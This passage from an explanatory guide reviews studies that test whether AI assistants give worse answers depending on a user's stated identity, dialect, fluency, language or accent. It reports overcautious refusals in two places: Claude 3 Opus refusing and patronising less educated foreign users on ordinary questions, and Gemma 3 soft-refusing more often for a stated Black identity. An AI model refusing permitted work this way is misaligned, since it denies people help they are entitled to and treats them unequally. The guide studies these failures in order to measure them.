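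The researchers also tried Claude and Llama models as judges and concluded that these did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.85, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 0.84, and the smallest Llama 3.1 reached only 0.26. But in the comparison of Hispanic and White users, the largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69, twice GPT-4o's figure. An evaluator therefore has to validate a judge separately for each trait, and may need different judges for different traits.

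Even for gender, the validation has two gaps. The sample covered the full range of ratings, but almost every pair in ordinary use is harmless, so the correlation doesn't show how often the judge raises false alarms in practice. False alarms that are equally common in both directions do cancel out in the net score. The researchers also favoured short requests and answers to save the workers' time, so the validation is least informative about long stories, even though stories had the highest scores.

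### The name test in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for models released in July, includes a narrower version of the test. The user opens with a line such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", giving a name typical of women or men, and after the model's greeting makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o is still the judge. The test uses over 600 requests that had drawn high rates of bias from GPT-4o mini. OpenAI describes them as about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and divides the score by ten to estimate bias in typical use.

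The division is the weakest step, because it assumes that every new model is ten times as biased on these requests as on ordinary ones. A model could have improved on some of GPT-4o mini's known failures but kept others. If its bias on the hard requests were only five times its ordinary bias, the published estimate would be half the true figure. The scores are still useful for comparing OpenAI models, since they all get the same requests and the same judge, but they don't cover race or the accuracy of the answers.

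OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has no section on bias. The company may still run the test internally, but readers can't use the card to compare the model with its predecessors on this measure.

### Biographies and exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, a study from MIT, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) used a much stronger sign of identity than a first name. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and recorded whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or refused to answer. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. As a control, each model also answered the questions without a biography.

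Four of the biographies combined high or low education with native or non-native English. The educated users were a neuroscientist from Boston and an astrophysicist from Mumbai. The less educated users were Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and Alexei, from a Russian village. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than in the control. On SciQ, Claude was significantly less accurate for the less educated users, GPT-4 was not, and Llama's drop was significant only for Alexei, and only at a lenient threshold. Overall, accuracy fell most for Alexei, who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

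The researchers wrote Jimmy's biography in dialect and Alexei's in broken English, so these results reflect both what users say about themselves and how they write. In another experiment, they kept the language very similar and varied only education and country. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
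|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, high education | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, high education | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, low education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, low education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly varied across user profiles. Claude's fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian and by no more than four for anyone else. Refusals may account for part of that drop, because they were counted as failures. GPT-4 led for every user profile, but its lead over Claude was 1.3 points for the educated American and 26.1 points for the less educated Iranian, an interaction of almost 25 points.

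Llama's results show why the choice of control matters. Compared with the question alone, Llama was 14 points less accurate on science questions for the less educated American and 21 points less accurate for the educated American. Any biography seems to have disrupted its answers to these questions, so the 14-point drop alone is not good evidence of bias against people with little schooling. On TruthfulQA, the same four biographies raised its accuracy from 44.1 percent to between 45.7 and 50.1 percent. A neutral biography would have separated the effect of education from the effect of having a biography.

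Country mattered less for highly educated users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the biographies of real PhD students to describe users from the United States, Iran and China. GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences by country, while Claude was less accurate for the Iranians on both sets of questions. When the researchers rewrote the biographies to describe less educated users, Claude's accuracy on SciQ fell to about 92 percent for the Americans, 84 percent for the Chinese and 80 percent for the Iranians. GPT-4's accuracy fell to between 93 and 94 percent for all three groups. GPT-4 had shown no such drop in the experiment with matched language, so its result seems to depend on how the evaluator words the biography.

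Each PhD student profile had a male and a female version that differed only in name. Averaged over the three countries, Claude answered 79.5 percent of the TruthfulQA questions correctly for the men and 77.4 percent for the women, a statistically significant difference. But there were only three names for each gender, so something about those names other than gender could have caused the difference.

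### Refusals and condescension

The clearest result was that Claude refused 10.9 percent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 percent in the control. Neither trait alone had this effect. Claude refused 3.01 percent of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77 percent from educated foreigners, so an evaluator who tested education and origin separately would have missed the problem. GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse any group more often than the control.

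Some of the refused questions were about weapons or nuclear power, where the user's country might have triggered a safety rule. Others were about anatomy, women's health or Judaism. One was about which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude told a less educated foreign user to discuss it with a doctor, but answered correctly for the other users and in the control.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also checked the refusals for condescending, patronising or mocking language. They found it in 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in less than 1 percent of those to highly educated users. If the same share applied to the less educated foreign users, about one in 20 of all the answers they received contained such language.

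The researchers made these judgements themselves, and blind grading would have been hard because many replies mentioned the user's village or imitated his English. Some of their examples of condescension also answer the question, including one that begins "A bar graph, Alexei", which was the correct answer. Some of the recorded refusals may therefore be answers that the scoring failed to match to an option. If so, the refusal rate would be too high, but the replies would still be condescending.

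Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies probably exaggerate the effects. A language model wrote many of them, and language models tend to caricature the people they portray. The set-up is also unusual, since few people begin a science question with a paragraph about fishing and old cars. But the researchers point out that memory features carry personal details into later conversations, so a milder version of this situation could be common.

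Newer models have long replaced all three, so the percentages don't describe any current assistant. Yildirim tested later Claude models, but with a different user trait, a mental health condition. Repeating the MIT experiment with current assistants would take little work, because the questions are public and come with an answer key. The evaluator might need harder questions, though, because current models may answer almost all of these correctly, and some may have been trained on them.

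### Why both results can be right

The OpenAI study found no difference in quality, and the MIT study found drops of up to 26 points. Both results could hold for the same model, partly because the MIT study used much stronger signs of identity. A first name was one short line in the user's profile. When Eloundou and colleagues put it in the custom instructions, ChatGPT's standard wording also included a statement that the profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests. The MIT biographies were whole paragraphs placed directly before the question, with no such statement.

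The traits also differ. A name may suggest a gender or an ethnicity, but that is little reason to change the content of a science answer. When a user reports little schooling, there is a reason to simplify the answer, and a model may go so far as to withhold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote replies in which Claude declined to answer because the question seemed too technical for the user's background.

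Differences in tasks and grading also made different results more likely. Most real requests contain no trap, and a judge that rates open-ended answers from 1 to 5 will overlook small errors. TruthfulQA's questions invite a false answer, and grading against an answer key catches every mistake. This could explain why changing only the name was associated with a two-point difference in Claude's accuracy, the one MIT result that comes close to contradicting OpenAI's.

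The choice of models may matter most. OpenAI tested only its own models, and in the MIT experiment with matched language, OpenAI's GPT-4 showed no significant differences either. The largest gaps were in Claude 3 Opus. The two studies therefore agree best where their models are most similar, and neither supports a general claim about AI assistants.

The two studies also differ on the effects of post-training. Eloundou and colleagues found that it reduced harmful stereotypes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that it contributes to the drop in accuracy, because human raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. Both could be true, since post-training could reduce stereotypes and still teach an assistant to give some users worse information. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so their explanation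 remains a guess.

An evaluator could settle much of this by testing each assistant with names and with biographies, using both everyday requests and exam questions for each. If a gap appeared only with biographies, whatever the task, the likely cause would be the strength of the sign or the trait it conveys. If a gap appeared only on exam questions, the likely cause would be the task or the grading. To estimate how an assistant treats people in ordinary use, the evaluator should choose signs as detailed as what the assistant's memory typically holds about a user. A vivid biography is better suited to testing how badly an assistant can fail.

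## Testing whether language and writing style change the answer

Most people never tell an assistant their ethnicity or schooling, but every request they send has a language, a dialect and a style. An evaluator can test whether these change the answer by sending the same request in several wordings. This is harder than changing a name because a new wording can change what the request asks for. Suppose the fluent version asks for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the less fluent version is "write landlord, heating problem". The second mentions neither the boiler nor the tone, so a worse email may be a reasonable answer to a vaguer request.

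Unlike a change of name, rewording can reveal the performance source of a group gap, although it usually can't separate performance from treatment.

### Keeping the request the same

Ready-made pairs of texts often differ in more than dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* examines a set of tweets in African American English that paid crowdworkers rewrote in standard American English. The workers were instructed to expand acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the standard versions more formal. Some also removed swear words they had been told to keep, and in over 10 percent of pairs the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. If an assistant responds more curtly to swearing, these pairs would make it look biased against the dialect.

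The best wording comes from people who speak the dialect and write their own requests for the task. A cheaper source is a rule-based tool such as Multi-VALUE, which inserts grammatical features that linguists have recorded in each dialect. The Rufus researchers used this tool and advise against asking a language model to write the dialect, because models exaggerate its features. The tool's output also had errors. It left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the originals, which would shrink any measured gap, and it made so many changes to some of the Appalachian prompts that the researchers judged the meaning lost and generated them again.

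Each version of a prompt should change only the feature under test, so an evaluator who also wants to test typos should vary them separately. The Rufus researchers wrote each question in six varieties of English and at several levels of formality, from correctly punctuated to unpunctuated with typos, making 720 prompts. This let them trace many of the failures to a missing "is". When a question about a product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered 6 percent of the prompts incorrectly (6 of 108). When otherwise identical questions left it out, as African American and Singaporean English often do, the figure was 69 percent (25 of 36), because Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. A person would understand both questions equally well, so this is worse service for the same request. The audit appeared in 2025, and Amazon may have fixed the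 problem since.

For less obvious edits, the evaluator has to check that the meaning stayed the same. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses 17,479 tweets. A Gemini model translated each one into standard English and then back into dialect, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then classified the tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The strictest measure kept only tweets where a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and the speakers found the back-translation natural. Gemma 3 labeled the dialect and standard versions differently in 15.1 percent of all pairs and 13.4 percent of the strictly checked ones, so changes in meaning explain little of the difference.

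The same paper argues that tests using synthetic dialect underestimate the effects of real dialect. Language models also exaggerate dialect features, so an effect measured with synthetic text could be too small or too large.

Large score gaps between dialects need the closest checking. In *EnDive* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89 percent of a set of school maths problems in standard English, 74 percent in African American English and 41 percent in colloquial Singaporean English. On a test of everyday cause and effect, its scores in five dialects were within about a point of its score in standard English. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved between 64 and 67 percent of the maths problems in every dialect. Scores this similar across such different dialects could mean that rewording the problems changed some of the correct answers, for example by dropping a number.

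Graders of open-ended answers also need a reference version, a clear statement of the request that they see whichever wording the model received. A grader who sees only a clumsily worded request may excuse a vague answer because the request was unclear. Using a reference version makes it more important to check that the rewording keeps the original meaning, because the grader will mark the answer down for missing anything the rewording left out.

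### FABLE: how much fluent English is worth

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built FABLE, a dataset for testing the effect of non-native English. It uses two of these safeguards, a meaning check and a reference version. They started with about 174,000 real English and Chinese requests for help with writing, such as summarising a text or drafting a message. A language model then translated Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, producing 190,911 variants.

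The levels came from a scale for marking essays by learners of English. It has five dimensions, each scored from 1 to 4: content (relevant and developed ideas), organization, vocabulary, language use (grammar and sentence structure) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). In one example, the user needs to reply to a foreign friend who wants to introduce Chinese food to classmates. The least fluent variant describes the friend's message as "send email ask about information", while the most fluent says the friend "has sent an email inquiring about relevant information".

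Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models, so the results don't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They had an LLM judge rate the answers from 1 to 5, giving it a clean translation of the request instead of the variant.

The models did not copy spelling mistakes or other surface errors into their answers, but they did mirror weak organization, vocabulary and content. A person who relies on a model to make up for limited English may therefore get back a poorly organized text. The evidence for this mirroring is less certain because it comes from only three models. Unexpectedly, better grammar and spelling in the request went with slightly lower scores for the answer, possibly because the five dimensions overlap too much for the analysis to separate them. Zhou and colleagues left organization out of their analysis of answer quality for this reason.

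Each additional point on one of the other four dimensions was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better, or 0.12 to 0.42 points better from the lowest level to the highest. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Someone who writes poor English is likely to score low on several dimensions at once, and the estimated effects add up. A request at the bottom of all four scales would get an answer roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than one at the top of all four, a large difference on a five-point scale.

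Part of this difference probably comes from changes in the request. At the lowest level of content, the instructions to the translating model called for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". A model that receives such a request has less information to use, however fairly it treats the user. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the meaning, where 5 meant no loss. Less fluent translations did not seem to lose more meaning, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a weak relationship. Mechanics had one of the two largest effects, and this result is more convincing because bad spelling and punctuation seldom change what someone is asking for.

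The main analysis also mostly compares different requests, since a random sample of 5,000 variants from 190,911 will seldom include two versions of the same request. In a second analysis, Zhou and colleagues paired Chinese requests that had similar meanings and translated them at different levels of fluency. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still had positive effects, organization had almost none, and language use had a negative one. This analysis again covered only three models.

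The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the average rating of two people on 100 answers. With a sample that small, the true value could be from about 0.40 to 0.67. A correlation this weak would be inadequate for judging single answers, but averaging over 170,000 answers removes most of the random error, though not systematic error. If the judge rates polished prose higher than people do, it will exaggerate the harm when a model mirrors a user's plain vocabulary. The check with human raters pooled all the answers, so it can't rule out this bias. A better check would have people rate the answers to a fluent and a less fluent version of the same request, then compare the gap in their ratings with the gap in the judge's.

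### Dialect compared with stated identity

FABLE changes how a request is written but gives no other information about the user. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares the effects of dialect and stated identity, using over 24,000 responses from two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models had to respond in one sentence to each of about 2,200 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions, the user was a sales executive who stated that he was Black, White or Singaporean. In two others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A control version used standard English and gave no identity.

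A stated Black identity raised Gemma's refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with a stated White identity. Qwen refused nothing. Almost 98 percent of the refusals were "soft", meaning Gemma did not do the task but cited no rule against it, often asking for the full prompt instead. The user then has to send another message, so even a soft refusal is a form of unequal service.

The stated Black identity drew 630 soft refusals, or about 29 percent of the prompts, and the other two stated identities averaged 424. African American English drew 116, the control (standard English with no stated identity) 95, and Singlish 16. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect sharply reduces refusals, which is true in comparison with a stated identity. Compared with the control, only Singlish reduced soft refusals, while African American English slightly increased them. Much of the contrast between dialect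 and stated identity therefore comes from adding a biography of any kind, which also disrupted one model's answers in the MIT study.

The answers to dialect prompts were also less sanitized. When the topic was a former US congressman convicted of corruption, users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while users who wrote in dialect got answers that mentioned the conviction or prison. An automatic classifier scored how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with standard English, the score was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singlish. These average differences are very small, and some users would prefer the franker answer, but the way people write should not affect how much information they get about the same politician.

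Haq and Saldías drafted the study's synthetic dialect text with the help of language models and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but no native speakers wrote it. They also used only one instruction for each dialect, which has the same weakness as using one name for each group. The Singlish instruction asked for an "answer" where the standard one asked for a "response", and this small difference could affect whether a model asks for the rest of an unfinished sentence. Testing several instructions per dialect, written by native speakers, would show whether the effect comes from the dialect or from the wording of one instruction.

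### Performance by language

Comparing languages requires translating every request, and a literal translation can be harder to understand than the original. To avoid this, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, had linguists adapt the test into their native languages. For example, the Russian version replaced "was helped" with "was saved", because the Russian verb for "help" has no passive. They also gave the test to 480 native speakers, 40 for each of 12 languages. If people do well in every language, a poor translation is unlikely to explain a model's low score in one of them.

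The test has 40 short puzzles. In one, the statement "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" is followed by the question of whether Mary deceived Lucy. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers in seven of the languages.

| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
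| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

None of the three models did best in English, and all did worst in Japanese and Greek. The leading model also changed with the language. Grok-3 beat GPT-4o by nine points in English but lost to it by five in Catalan, a crossover interaction of 14 points. An evaluator who tested only in English would therefore have recommended the weaker of the two for this task in Catalan.

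It is unclear how far these results apply to other tasks. Each model answered the same 40 questions 120 times in each language, which gives a precise score on those questions but little evidence about other sentences. The near-chance scores in Japanese may reflect one difficult sentence structure rather than a general weakness in the language. Moskvina and colleagues tested the models through their APIs, and all three models are now old.

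A broader test also found large differences between languages. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, read exam questions aloud to nine models. With the answer options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80 to 82 percent of questions correctly in English but only 62 to 67 percent in Chinese and Korean. These scores depend on both understanding speech and knowing the subject, so they don't show which was weaker.

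### Accent and voice input

Voice input avoids the rewording problem because an evaluator can play the same sentence in different accents. However, the model may mishear the words, which could also cause a gap. Several recent tests cover commercial systems, but they use the models available to developers, not the voice mode of a consumer app.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, had synthetic voices with different accents read 120 short texts, each followed by a comprehension question, to one OpenAI model and one Google model. Each accent had six voices of different genders and ages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

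| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |

Both models had a gap of about five points between the American and Mandarin accents. The gaps differed by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The Google model led for every accent, so there is no sign that the better model depends on the accent. However, Google's own speech synthesizer produced all the voices, which might give its model an advantage. The synthesizer may also have made some accents less clear than they would be in real speech, which would create a gap in both models.

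Wei and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored practically the same with American, British and Indian accents. This is compatible with Shamsaie and Modarressi's result, because they found a gap of only two to three points between American and Indian accents, and a test with 400 questions per setting could miss a gap of that size.

When a test uses recordings of real people, differences in audio quality can look like an effect of accent. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, transcribed American accents better than British, and British better than Indian. This order resembles the accent biases that earlier studies found in speech recognizers, but audio quality could also have produced it.

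Background noise also has to be equally common in every group. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation systems that included OpenAI's GPT-Live, found about the same error rate for 25 messages that a classifier had labelled mostly South Asian as for the rest. But 16 of the 25 had a fan running in the background, so the test can't separate the effect of the accent from the effect of the fan. Results for one system may not apply to another. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognizers, which only transcribe, on several groups of accents, most of them British. The difference between the best- and worst-served accents was 1.6 percentage points for one recognizer and 9.4 for another, which did especially badly on Scottish speech.

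To find out whether a gap comes from mishearing, an evaluator can ask the model to transcribe each recording. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) did this with three speech models. Two of them transcribed all six accents about equally well, with 5.8 to 9.1 percent of words wrong, so mishearing could hardly explain a difference in their answers. An evaluator can also test whether the model recognises the accent. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), GPT Realtime 2 named a speaker's accent correctly in at most one of 15 attempts per speaker. This makes mishearing the likelier cause of the OpenAI model's five-point gap but doesn't prove it, because a model may react to an accent it can't name. The same test applies to written dialect. According to *DialectLLM* (2026), even Claude Opus 4.1 has trouble identifying which English dialect a user is writing.

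A misheard word can cause more problems in a longer conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on customer service calls in which a language model played the caller. A misheard name or order number could prevent an agent from finding the customer's account. In the 114 retail tasks, changing the callers from American voices to varied accents lowered the success rate from 45 to 44 percent for Google, from 71 to 60 percent for OpenAI and from 48 to 30 percent for xAI.

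OpenAI led in both conditions, but Google and xAI changed places. xAI was three points ahead of Google with American voices and 14 points behind with varied accents, a change of 17 points. If each figure comes from one attempt at each task, and the attempts are independent, the margin of error for that change is about 18 points, so the swap could be due to chance. xAI's own score fell by 18 points, which is more than its margin of error of about 12, but the drop may not be entirely due to accent because the seven synthetic callers also differed in speaking style. Separating the two effects would require several speakers for each accent, all following the same script.

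## Comparing assistants with real users

A test with fixed requests needs no participants, but it can't show what happens when people choose what to ask, how to follow up and when to stop. To learn whether the best assistant differs between user groups, an evaluator has to recruit people from those groups and let them use the assistants. The result depends on how many assistants each person uses, whether they know the brands, who chooses the tasks, and whether the evaluator collects ratings or checks outcomes.

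### One assistant each or several

If each person uses only one assistant, the ratings reflect the raters as well as the assistants. Some people give high marks to everything, and an assistant will look better if more of them happen to use it. Averaging out differences between raters takes many people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 150 people each rated a language model from one of three providers. No rating differed significantly between providers. But the largest difference was 0.70 scale points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.73 or more, so it may well have missed a real difference of half a point.

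If each person rates every assistant, the evaluator can compare ratings within each person, so a habit of giving high marks cancels out. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 530 people from 52 countries, who compared four versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama. In each of four rounds, participants typed an opening request, saw all four answers side by side and picked the best. They then continued all four conversations, ranked the models and rated each one from 0 to 100. The models appeared in random positions under labels such as "Model A", which the researchers reassigned in every round.

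The choice after the opening request is the cleanest comparison because all four models have then received the same words. The later ratings cover whole conversations, but the format is unlike ordinary use. Participants had to spend only two minutes in total on the four conversations.

For longer tasks, people usually have to use the assistants one after the other, and someone who has found the answer with assistant A already knows it when starting with B. The evaluator therefore needs pairs of equally difficult tasks and should have half of each user group start with A and half with B. For outcomes that build up over weeks, such as learning a language, it is usually only practical to give each person one assistant.

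### Hiding the brand

People sometimes judge the same text differently depending on where they think it came from. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated the quality of written advice. Their average rating was 3.91 when the advice was labelled as human-written and 3.60 when it was labelled as AI-written, regardless of who had actually written it. In a 100-person experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), source labels had little effect on most ratings of medical answers, although people trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as coming from a doctor.

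Neither study tested brands, but a brand could have the same effect. Suppose younger people already like ChatGPT and older people have mostly heard of Gemini. If the names are visible, each group might favour the assistant it knows, and the evaluator would report a crossover unrelated to the answers. Hiding the brand prevents this, so showing it makes sense only if the evaluator wants to know which product people would be happier with, reputation included.

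To hide the brand, the evaluator usually has to build a neutral interface and connect it to the models through their APIs. The study then compares models, and its results may not hold for the assistants. Some participants may still recognise an assistant by its style. Asking participants at the end to guess which one they used will show how many did.

### Set tasks or the person's own

When a study sets the tasks, all participants attempt the same ones, and the evaluator can prepare an answer key. But set tasks can hide unequal service, as matching did in the Bing study. An assistant that answers pension questions poorly will look fine to older users if the study only asks them to write a poem.

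When people bring their own requests, the ratings better reflect what each group experiences. But a group's average may be low because its members asked harder questions. This seriously complicates measuring gaps between groups, but it matters less for comparing assistants if each person sends the same request to all of them. If older users ask harder questions, for example, every assistant gets those questions.

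One compromise is to set the topic but let participants write their own requests. Kirk and colleagues asked people to talk about anything they liked in one round, and about their values, a controversial subject or their emotional wellbeing in the others. An evaluator could add one or two set tasks with known answers to see whether a difference between groups persists when everyone has the same task.

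### Ratings and checked outcomes

Ratings are easy to collect for any task, but people often can't tell whether an answer is right. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* judged low-accuracy AI answers to be about as valid as doctors' answers. People may also reward qualities that do them little good. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred the models trained on people's preferences, but that training had made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. If one user group enjoys flattery more than another, the two groups could give their highest ratings to different assistants even though the same assistant is more useful to both.

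Checking outcomes, such as whether the person found the right figure in a spreadsheet, applies the same standard to every group. But it works only for tasks with a right answer, and it doesn't measure whether the person found the experience tiring or insulting. Where possible, an evaluator should collect user ratings as well, because it is informative when the two measures disagree. If a group succeeds as often as others but gives lower ratings, the assistant may be giving correct answers in an unpleasant tone, or the group may be using the rating scale differently.

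### When groups use the rating scale differently

Survey researchers have found that, whatever the question, some people tend to agree, some choose the ends of the scale, and some stay near the middle. According to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, these habits vary with ethnicity and culture and can produce false differences between groups on five-point scales. *Clusters of cultures* reports that agreeing regardless of content is more common among older and less educated people, and in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. An evaluator who asks people whether they agree that "the assistant was helpful" could therefore find an age gap that has nothing to do with the assistant.

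Evaluators can check whether user groups use the rating scale differently by having everyone rate the same reference answers, chosen to range from poor to good. For example, one group might avoid the ends of a five-point scale.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reference answer | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Good reference answer | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Assistant A | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Assistant B | 3.6 | 3.3 |

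Assistant A seems to have a group gap of 0.7 points, with a rating of 4.4 in group 1 and 3.7 in group 2. Its lead over B is also larger in group 1 (0.8 points) than in group 2 (0.4 points). However, group 1 rates the reference answers 3.0 points apart, while group 2 rates them only 1.5 points apart. Doubling the distance of group 2's ratings from the midpoint of 3 changes A's rating from 3.7 to 4.4 and B's from 3.3 to 3.6, the same as in group 1, so both the gap and the difference in A's lead came from the way group 2 used the scale.

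It would do less damage if group 2 instead gave every answer half a point less. Each assistant would then appear to serve group 2 worse, but A's lead over B would be the same in both groups. Neither rating habit can make a person who prefers A's answer rate B's higher. A crossover in ratings is therefore hard to explain by scale use alone, although averages can occasionally change order if one assistant's answers vary much more in quality than the other's.

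The technique comes from health surveys, where researchers call the reference cases anchoring vignettes. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* applies it to ratings of a service. Refugees rated their own last visit to a doctor and some fictional visits, such as one with a wait of several hours. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* uses four vignettes for a five-point scale, one for each boundary between neighbouring options. It also states the method's two assumptions, that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way and that each person rates their own case by the same standard as the vignettes.

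Both assumptions can fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* checked them against objective measures of mobility and cognition among people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. Neither assumption held between countries, and differences in age, sex and education drove the failures. With assistants, the most likely failure is a difference in taste. If older people rate a short reference answer higher than younger people do, they may prefer short answers rather than use the scale differently. An evaluator can compare how each group ranks the reference answers. A different order suggests a difference in taste, while the same order with different spacing suggests a difference in scale use.

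Checked task success can serve the same purpose as the objective measures in the health study. Suppose one group rates an assistant 4.2 and another rates it 3.7. If both groups complete 70 percent of the tasks, the gap must come from how they use the rating scale or from something else other than task success. If the second group completes only 55 percent, worse service probably explains at least some of the gap.

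Another remedy is to rescale each person's ratings to a common average and spread. For this reason, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which contains 1,500 people's ratings of language models, compares raw scores with scores rescaled within each person. Rescaling works for comparing assistants when each person has rated several. It can't be used to measure a gap between groups, because it gives every person, and therefore every group, the same average.

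### The Keirsey study

Yunusov and colleagues directly tested whether different kinds of people prefer different models by comparing GPT-4 with Claude 3.5. Each of the 32 students used one model, so there were four people in each combination of personality type and model. They all used the same interface and did not know which model they had. The four set tasks were to analyse a table of student loans, write poems, improve an email to a professor and identify a lost city from clues. Students sent an average of 4.8 prompts per task and then rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

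The two models had almost the same average rating overall, 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude. But Rationals, the analytical type, rated GPT-4 at 4.3 and Claude at 3.7, while Idealists, the imaginative type, rated GPT-4 at 3.6 and Claude at 4.4. The table breaks these ratings down by task, and each task figure is the average of four people's ratings.

| | Loan data | Poems | Email | Lost city | Average |
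|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationals, GPT-4 | 3.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.31 |
| Rationals, Claude 3.5 | 2.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Idealists, GPT-4 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 3.63 |
| Idealists, Claude 3.5 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.38 |

The published figures contain two errors. The Rationals' average for Claude works out at 3.56, not 3.7, so each type preferred its favourite by 0.75 points and the interaction is 1.5 points instead of 1.4. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 2.30 for the Rationals' ratings of Claude on the loan data, but four ratings from 1 to 5 with an average of 2.75 can't have a standard deviation above 2.06. Neither error changes the overall findings much.

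To express the size of the preferences, Yunusov and colleagues used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (average 1 − average 2) / standard deviation

Labeling advice as human or AI changed its ratings by 0.31 points, with a standard deviation of 1.18, which gives a Cohen's d of 0.26. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large. Yunusov and colleagues report d values of 1.31 for the Rationals and 1.44 for the Idealists.

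These values can be reproduced exactly from the four task averages in each row of the table. For the Rationals, the task averages have a pooled standard deviation of 0.573, and 0.75 / 0.573 = 1.31. For the Idealists, the calculation is 0.75 / 0.520 = 1.44. The researchers therefore divided the preferences by the variation between tasks, when they should have used the variation in ratings between people of the same type. The variation between tasks is little help in predicting whether another four Rationals would agree with the first four.

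The paper calls the preferences significant but reports no significance test. Even if the two values of d had described people, with four people per cell they would give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.09. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, and the usual threshold is 0.05.)

A better calculation uses the paper's standard deviations for each task. The result depends on how strongly a person's ratings of different tasks are correlated, which the paper does not report. The table shows the p-values for no correlation and for perfect correlation.

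| | Ratings unrelated | Ratings perfectly related |
|---|---|---|
| Rationals prefer GPT-4 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Idealists prefer Claude 3.5 | 0.054 | 0.26 |
| Interaction between these two types | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Interaction across all four types | 0.08 | 0.56 |

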